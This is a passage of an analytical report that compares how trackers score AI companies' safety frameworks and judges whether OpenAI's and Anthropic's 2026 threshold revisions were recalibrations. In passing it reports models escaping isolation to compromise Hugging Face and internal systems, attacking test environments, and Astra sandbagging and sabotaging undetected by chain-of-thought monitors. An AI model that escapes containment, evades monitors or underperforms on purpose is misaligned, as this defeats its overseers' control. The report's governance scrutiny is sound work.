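Stein-Perlman also wrote the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in which he spotted the ambiguity about long-range autonomy ten months before OpenAI did. He called the April 2025 version of the framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

It was better partly because it covered the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm while in use inside the company. The Beta edition had only one sentence on alignment. OpenAI had also corrected an approach to misuse that he considered confused. Under that approach, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning its tests for dangerous capabilities on the model with the safeguards in place. But a model that refuses a plain request may still comply after a jailbreak, so a good result would have been very weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

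His main objection was that OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without saying how much evidence would be enough. He thought that standard could apply to any level of danger. The High threshold for biology had a similar gap, because OpenAI didn't say whether a model had to help 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a known threat.

Other readers counted some of the same changes as losses. In the Beta edition, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In version 2, it promised outside evaluation only for releases that it decided warranted it. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the original promise, a fact that comparing the two texts would not reveal.

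SaferAI and Stein-Perlman disagreed about another deletion. The Beta edition had set up a workstream to look for unidentified kinds of danger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and her SaferAI colleagues cite the old workstream as evidence that companies can make such a commitment, and they found that nine of twelve companies now make none. Stein-Perlman welcomed the deletion because he thought the workstream had never made sense and OpenAI hadn't acted on it. SaferAI treats the search for unknown risks as one of the foundations of risk management, so a company that drops it will lose marks even if it never did the work.

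They also judged the competitor clause differently. Stein-Perlman approved of it because OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to share information proving it. He didn't trust the company to do this, but he thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, and he preferred an admission to silence. Stelling and colleagues were more worried about standards falling across the industry, and the clause could have both effects.

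Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI's leaders to get their way on approvals whatever the Safety Advisory Group or the board thought. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for that group and 90% for its board's oversight of risk. They were scoring whether OpenAI had described a suitable structure, while Stein-Perlman was guessing whether that structure would restrain anyone. They gave Anthropic only 25% for board oversight because it has no dedicated risk committee, even though Anthropic's board has to approve a revision before it takes effect and OpenAI's board does not. A high governance score is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have blocked a particular revision.

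### SaferAI's before-and-after comparisons

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, taken from a scheme that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions it, 50% if it addresses it moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A framework scores lower if it says that the company "may" do something than if it says the company "will". Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed every score.

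The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.)

xAI and Google DeepMind both published new versions while the team was working, which let it compare the scores before and after. The table lists the weakenings the team found and the criteria on which each company lost marks.

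| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Criteria whose scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes | Outside verification of safeguards; outside repetition of safeguard tests; involvement of external auditors |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | "Would" in its commitments, including one to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" throughout, including "we may notify" | Outside verification of safeguards; escalation procedures; sharing information with outside bodies |
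| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Monitoring after release would draw on misuse incidents, further tests, statistics and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring", without the list | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety cases "will be updated" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Specific threshold definitions, including two for cyberattacks with numerical benchmarks | More general definitions, with only one for cyberattacks | Definition of thresholds; definition of acceptable risk |
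| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | No provision for comparing risk with competitors' | A small added risk relative to competitors can help justify a release | Definition of acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

The team accepted that some of these changes might reflect learning, but complained that neither company had justified them clearly. It contrasted these changes with version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic explained at length but published too late for the team to score. SaferAI therefore applies only a basic version of the test of reasons, checking that a company gave some.

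The comparison leaves out improvements, such as those Zhu counted in the same Google DeepMind revision. SaferAI's overall scores barely moved, perhaps because of these improvements, so they reflect almost nothing in the table. SaferAI gave xAI 18% and Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025, before either revision, and 16% and 20% in the later study. Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34% over the same period even though it published no new version, so xAI's two-point fall is hardly larger than the differences rescoring produces.

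The footnote about timing concerns xAI, whose February draft set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues credit AI Lab Watch with the observation. Of everything these trackers reported, this comes closest to goalpost shifting as defined here, because the threshold disappeared about a month after a model passed it. But xAI hadn't yet adopted the draft as its policy. Nobody outside the company knows when it decided to remove the thresholds, and it may have planned to replace them all along.

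SaferAI scored whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, and acknowledged that a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything. A company might therefore lose no marks for raising a threshold, though it would lose marks for making one vaguer. SaferAI also scored only the frameworks, not companies' compliance with them, so xAI lost no marks for releasing a coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty.

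### Four developers and a "moving goalpost"

The harshest judgment came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the phrase as "moving the goalposts".

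The detailed findings are narrower than the headline. The institute attributes the remark about undermining frameworks to one reviewer, who was talking about Anthropic's retreat. The comment it quotes about OpenAI is about the competitor clause, not a pledge to pause. According to another comment, Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreats, but doesn't ask the same of OpenAI or Meta.

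The institute's findings on frameworks also don't compare the dates of the revisions with the dates when models reached thresholds. "Moving goalpost" here means only that the commitments became weaker, and the four companies could have had quite different motives for weakening them.

Russell went further in a statement published with the index, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. His description partly fits Anthropic, whose policy now allows such a release if the company explains its reasons, but it fits Meta less well, since Meta still requires strong evidence that its protections work.

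The grades don't match the comments. The next table compares the 2026 safety framework grades with those in the summer and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

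Anthropic's grade rose in the same edition that criticized its retreat, and Meta's grade rose too. The experts were grading the whole framework, and they liked Anthropic's detailed definitions, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its arrangements for outside review. A company's grade can therefore rise even after it drops a promise that its graders consider very important, if it improves enough on other points.

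Google DeepMind's grade rose from D+ to C+ in the first edition after version 3.0, even though SaferAI had found five weakenings in that revision. The grade then fell to C after version 3.1, but that version strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The 2026 reviewers may have been reacting to the loss of the older pause commitments, which version 3.1 did not restore.

But the grades also depend on who gives them. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert grades every subject. The institute averages the results and keeps individual grades confidential. One new expert joined the panel for 2026. A change of a third of a grade could come from the panel as easily as from the company. The evidence can also be out of date. The experts' sheet listed xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had published another version that December.

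Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns, including Sneha Revanur, who leads the advocacy group Encode. That is a reason to check the panel's descriptions of companies' behavior, though most of the textual changes it describes are easy to confirm. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalized companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral didn't address the charge about revisions, and it has published no framework to revise.

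The trackers also use one another's work. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade frameworks, though the institute's own experts assigned the grades. It took a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch for another part of the index. When SaferAI and the institute both report that a company has weakened its framework, they may be relying on the same reading of the same passage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators.

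### Why a large change can barely move a score

The trackers' overall scores differ more than their verdicts do. The table compares the scores in AI Lab Watch (2025), as of that July, with those in SaferAI's study.

| Developer | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% |
| Meta | 5% | 21% |
| xAI | 3% | 16% |

Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind with SaferAI but far below it with AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit promises about modeling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's wording left it more discretion. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch gave credit for testing models and publishing safety research, and Google DeepMind does much more of both. Neither score is wrong, and a reader needs both to judge whether a company keeps its promises.

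Revising a danger threshold would barely change a company's score on AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman gave the most weight to assessing risks (27%) and to preparing for models that scheme against their developers (21%), and he had no category for the strength of a company's framework. About 78% of Anthropic's points came from risk assessment and safety research, so it would have kept most of its score if it had deleted half of its policy but kept testing and publishing as before.

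SaferAI does score the text, but each promise is a small part of the total. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they don't quite, a company that went from 75% to zero on one of them would lose

75 ÷ 65 ≈ 1.2 points

overall. That is about what Anthropic lost between July 2025 and the study without revising anything. A company could abandon the promise that mattered most to its critics and see no more change in its score than it might get from a second opinion.

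In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't feel great about his scores and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman had already answered a similar complaint by saying that the numbers were informative and much better than any existing substitute. His defense seems right for comparing companies in a given month, but less so for judging a company's change to one clause.

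Scores from different dates are comparable only if the tracker measured the same things both times. In 2024, SaferAI counted system cards and research papers as well as frameworks, but the later study covers only frameworks. SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in July 2025 than in its first round. A change in what SaferAI counted could explain part of such a drop.

Even a genuine fall doesn't show why a company revised a threshold. None of these trackers sees a company's unpublished test results or the discussions behind a revision, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Trackers can examine what companies publish, but in June 2025 Stein-Perlman concluded that companies' reports on their tests mostly didn't support their claims. If so, outsiders often can't be sure whether a model had reached a threshold, let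 alone whether the company revised the threshold for that reason.

The trackers' notes are more useful than their scores for judging a revision. SaferAI published the passage and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader can compare the relevant clause with the new version and disagree with the score. The reader should also check which version a tracker scored. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings that July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

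AI Lab Watch has no such update. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, though he said he might return or hand the site to someone else. Among the trackers, he had been the most willing to say that looser text could make a better policy.

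## Applying the criteria to two revisions of 2026

AI Lab Watch closed too early to judge two of the most important revisions of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and while its Astra model was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research three times between February and July, and disclosed in November that it had met the threshold.

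A reader can judge both revisions on the same sheet. It has a line for what changed, a line for each of the four tests (timing, direction, approval and reasons) and a line for the verdict. Three more lines make it harder for readers to reach the verdict they wanted: the most favorable reading of the record, the least favorable, and the missing fact that would do most to change the verdict. If the developer hasn't published something, the reader enters "not public" instead of leaving a blank, because a blank tempts people to guess, and they tend to guess generously about companies they like.

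The verdict comes with a percentage, which is a subjective estimate of the chance that the revision was a recalibration and not goalpost shifting. A figure near 50% means that the public evidence hardly favors either answer.

### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers the High level in much more detail than Critical. For Critical models, OpenAI required safeguards during development as well as before release, but it didn't specify them. It said it would "halt further development" until it had defined safeguards and security standards good enough for Critical, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

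So the default was a halt, which OpenAI could lift by writing the missing standard. That gave the company a reason to write it early, and by the summer of 2026 the company was running out of time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | It said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
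| 18 August | It announced the rewrite, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | It declared Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It released Astra |
| 28 September | It said it was working on a framework for safety documentation during training |
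| 18 November | It published a description of how it manages risk from training to release |

OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It paused only some of the model's training and evaluations, and said in August that the rest already met its strictest security requirements. This partial pause satisfied the halt clause only if those requirements count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI could reasonably say that they do, since the clause requires it only to specify a standard, and it had specified one for security.

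The standard for safeguards is harder to find. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that the safeguards had to stop attackers from misusing Astra and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In the same post, it found that Astra's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI may have settled the standard weeks earlier, but outsiders saw it at the same time as the result.

### Has OpenAI published a new framework?

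On 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its new safeguards and reflect what future models could do. Reporters at a briefing that day heard of more extensive changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI believed the framework no longer fit the systems it was building.

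By the next day, OpenAI had removed the April 2025 framework from the featured resources on its safety page and added the August announcement, according to an automated comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI was promoting different documents but still following the same rules. When OpenAI released Astra two weeks later, its *Safety overview* (2026) still described the model as Critical "under our Preparedness Framework".

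OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, gave a sign of where the rewrite might be heading. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

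The November document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers a model from research through internal use to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the main new controls in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains models in an environment with no internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

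These rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI described in August, when it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts were false before they were expected to pause the work. (The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the figures don't measure the same thing.) But the November document is organized by stage, not by level of capability, and nothing in its outline changes the High or Critical thresholds.

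OpenAI had not published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by early December. Version 2 is therefore still the text to hold OpenAI to, and we can judge the rewrite only by what the company has announced and done so far.

### The four tests applied to OpenAI

**Timing.** OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical and two weeks before saying that it was. On a simple reading, the rewrite fails this test. OpenAI also missed its own target, which was to update the framework before any model reached that level. In Version 2, OpenAI had promised a review at least once a year, so one was due in April 2026. The result of any such review is not public.

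But the order of events in July and August helps OpenAI's case. OpenAI began restricting its research runs immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before it had the Astra results that worried it, and it said Astra had played no part in the break-in. Because OpenAI was already tightening its rules for a different reason, outsiders can see part of what it would have done if Astra had scored lower.

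**Direction.** Everything OpenAI has announced so far makes its practice stricter, and some of it has been expensive. The wording of the threshold hasn't changed. OpenAI hasn't made public what will happen to the halt clause, the most important part of the rewrite. Requiring safety documentation before every frontier run would tighten the policy, because it would cover models well below Critical. But if OpenAI required the documentation *instead of* a halt, it would weaken the consequence at the top level, much as Anthropic did when it replaced its promise to pause with reports.

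**Approval.** OpenAI's leaders have the final say on changes. They appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them, to one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Who is drafting the new version is not public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a dispute over whether the team behind this work still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

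OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would get access to independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could make it embarrassing for OpenAI to publish a weak framework, but evaluating the safeguards doesn't give these outside groups a vote on the rules about them.

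**Reasons.** OpenAI gave new evidence about the danger. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. This evidence is unusually easy to check because one victim was outside OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

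This explains why OpenAI needed stricter rules for models under test, but not why anyone would need to change what happens at Critical. OpenAI hasn't yet said that it will make such a change.

### Two readings of OpenAI's summer

On the most favorable reading, OpenAI did what a careful developer should do when its rules turn out to be incomplete. It acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, delayed a valuable model, and left the threshold unchanged even though moving it would have been convenient. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

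The results also improved. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

On the least favorable reading, OpenAI had sixteen months to write a standard for Critical and didn't publish one. When a model arrived, the company paused the work that was easiest to criticize, restarted a large run, and declared the model Critical four days later. It then approved its own safeguards and released the model two days after that. The release came only 27 days after the first public doubt. On this view, the promised rewrite lets OpenAI replace an awkward clause when it is no longer useful to anyone.

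OpenAI's own published findings give this reading some support. The company relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Still, one of OpenAI's two requirements for safeguards at Critical was that they catch harmful actions by the model, and the monitors had become less reliable just as they became more important.

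The date on which OpenAI settled its standard for Critical is the missing fact that would most change the verdict. If OpenAI settled it before restarting the large run on 28 August, it followed its halt clause, though narrowly. If it wrote the standard afterwards, or never wrote one, it kept training when its own rule required it to stop, and the rewrite would look like a way of permitting what it had already done.

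The changes so far look like a recalibration (about 80% confidence). They burden OpenAI, they all make its practice stricter, and they began before the result that might have made them look suspicious. This estimate doesn't cover whatever OpenAI eventually writes about the Critical threshold, which nobody outside the company can judge yet.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published plenty of text, and the difficulty is deciding what its edits did. The threshold has changed as follows since May 2025. The last row, on the current policy, relies on an article by Zinner that credits a bot as co-author, so its details are worth checking against Anthropic's redline.

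| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and a "dramatic acceleration" of progress | For the upper level, progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The lower level is gone. The upper one includes AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
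| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two routes | That pace, and also the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help |

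The table omits versions 3.2 and 3.3 because, judging by the summaries on Anthropic's policy page, they did not change this threshold. Version 3.2 dealt with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised a different threshold, the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It also changed how Anthropic updates its risk assessments of individual models between regular reports, and made minor changes to terminology.

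In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that doubling "progress" meant doubling how fast AI systems improve, not how much researchers get done. In its example, models normally gain a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another 3 from better algorithms. Twice that rate means fitting two years of gains into one:

3 × 3 = 9

9 × 9 = 81

So AI would have to raise a 9-fold yearly gain to 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's productivity probably wouldn't be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Anthropic therefore chose the reading under which its models would reach the threshold later. But this reading also fits the 2024 definition better, because that definition was based on growth in effective compute, not staff productivity.

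The change of baseline got less attention and may matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more money and more chips alone would have made AI progress 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as it was between 2018 and 2024. Under version 3.0, read literally, the threshold was twice the old pace. Under version 3.1, it is twice the pace expected without AI's help, or 2 × 1.5 = 3 times the old pace. Progress at 2.5 times the old pace would meet the first definition but not the second.

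Anthropic has a good argument for the newer baseline, since the threshold is supposed to detect AI speeding up its own development, not faster progress from a larger budget. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic has to estimate it, and a higher estimate makes the threshold harder to reach.

The second baseline, presumably added in version 3.4, partly addresses that worry because it uses a pace that Anthropic has observed. But if progress has to be double both baselines, the threshold is twice the larger one. Adding a second baseline can then raise the threshold but can't lower it.

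### What happened as the models got closer

Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold at an awkward time. Fourteen days earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had admitted that it was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. It had already said the same about the previous model, Opus 4.5, in that model's system card.

During the summer, estimates of the acceleration were close to the upper threshold of 2. Anthropic's August Risk Report, as Zinner quotes it, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but 1.97 is only just below the threshold. With Anthropic's example of a 9-fold yearly gain, a factor of 1.97 would raise the gain to about 76-fold (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No current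 method can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Version 3.4, with its revised definition, had taken effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's public statements then changed quickly, mostly in the prospectus for its share offering:

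- **26 October:** the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- **2 November:** it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past.
- **9 November:** in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, it said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
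- **10 November:** it told investors that it had met the threshold.

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on what it expected from future models, and the policy lets it count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications".

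On 30 November, Anthropic announced a slowdown, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that companies had to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following such rules voluntarily.

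### The four tests applied to Anthropic

**Timing.** All three edits came when Anthropic had reason to think that its models were close to the thresholds. It deleted the lower threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out having crossed it, and revised the upper one a week before the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed it. But version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy, and Anthropic's staff had been discussing that rewrite since January 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. The date when they decided to drop the lower threshold is not public.

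**Direction.** On the whole, the changes loosened the thresholds. Anthropic removed one, and its edits to the other probably moved it further away or left it in place. Anthropic seems to have seen a drawback in this. In version 3.1, it wrote that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which fairly describes the one it had just removed.

The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic's newer commitments address much of what the affirmative case covered. That case went with the lower threshold and was about the risk of misaligned goals. The newer policy has a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage the organization using it, and Anthropic promises to discuss its models' capabilities, their behavior and its own monitoring in its Risk Reports.

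**Approval.** The public does not know whether anyone on Anthropic's board or in the Long-Term Benefit Trust dissented, what the directors knew about the models' scores when they voted, or who decided in November that the company had met the threshold.

**Reasons.** For version 3.1, Anthropic said that readers had found the wording unclear, and anyone who reads the old text can see that it was. It said the threshold it revised in version 3.4 had been difficult to apply, and the narrow gap between 1.97 and 2 supports this. The best available reason for removing the lower threshold is the complaint from February that judging it had become too subjective. That might justify replacing a threshold, but it's a weaker argument for deleting one, especially as Anthropic had treated similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 as grounds for more protection.

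### Two readings of Anthropic's edits

The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it declared the threshold met. A company that had rewritten a definition to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to announce, four months after the last edit, that it had crossed it. Anthropic could have justified waiting by citing its newest model, which it judged to fall short, or the researchers who leaned toward "not yet". Instead it relied on forecasts, which let it act sooner, and then held back products it could have sold. On this reading, the edits brought the threshold in line with its original intent, and Anthropic then applied it against its own interests.

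On the least favorable reading, Anthropic first removed the consequence of crossing the threshold, then adjusted the definition while its models caught up, and admitted the crossing only once doing so would change little. By November, crossing the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to pause unless it was well ahead of its rivals or they were all adequately protected. Most of what it had planned for this level, such as ambitious security research and central logs of its AI development, was already under way or on its list of goals. Anthropic also made the admission in a document for investors, where leaving out something important could have exposed it to lawsuits.

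The slowdown of 30 November is weaker evidence against that reading than it may appear, because the policy did not clearly require it. Version 3.1 had added a reminder that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, and Anthropic could end such a pause just as freely. The slowdown also fits the threshold poorly, because AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly through the developer's internal use, which pausing general release does not by itself slow down. It is not clear from the public record whether the November determination led to the slowdown, but the gap of only twenty days suggests a connection.

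The redefinitions in versions 3.1 and 3.4 look like recalibrations, with about 70% confidence, because they addressed real problems with the wording and didn't stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met. Confidence is only 55% that the removal of the lower threshold in version 3.0 was also a recalibration. The timing was suspicious and Anthropic gave no specific explanation, but the removal spared the company very little, because it was already publishing reports on its models' sabotage risk.

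Learning when the lower threshold first disappeared from the drafts of version 3.0 would change that figure most, and Anthropic could show this by publishing one dated page. If a draft from early 2025 already left the threshold out, its removal could not have been a reaction to Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and the chance of a recalibration would rise to perhaps 85%. If the threshold was still there when Opus 4.5's results came in, goalpost shifting would become the more likely explanation.

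### Both cases on one sheet

| | OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Stricter monitoring, isolation and training rules. The text on Critical is unchanged, and no version 3 has appeared | Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the upper one |
| Timing | Announced after the first worrying Astra results, but the tightening began before them | All three edits came when models were thought to be close. Date of the decision to drop the lower threshold: not public |
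| Direction | Stricter so far. Future of the halt clause: not public | Mostly looser, with Risk Reports covering part of the loss |
| Approval | Chief executive or a delegate. Drafters and any objections: not public | Board, after consulting the trust. Any dissent and the evidence directors saw: not public |
| Reasons | New evidence of danger, which outsiders can partly check. It doesn't bear on the halt clause | Good for the redefinitions, thin for the removal |
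| Most favorable reading | OpenAI acted on doubt, accepted delays and left the threshold alone | Anthropic clarified the threshold, then declared it met before it had to |
| Least favorable reading | OpenAI never published a Critical standard, approved its own safeguards and will now rewrite the clause it strained | Anthropic removed the consequence first and admitted crossing the threshold once that cost little |
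| Missing fact that matters most | When OpenAI settled its standard for Critical | When the lower threshold first disappeared from the drafts of version 3.0 |
| Verdict | Recalibration so far, 80%. No verdict yet on Critical | Redefinitions: recalibration, 70%. Removal of the lower threshold: recalibration, 55% |
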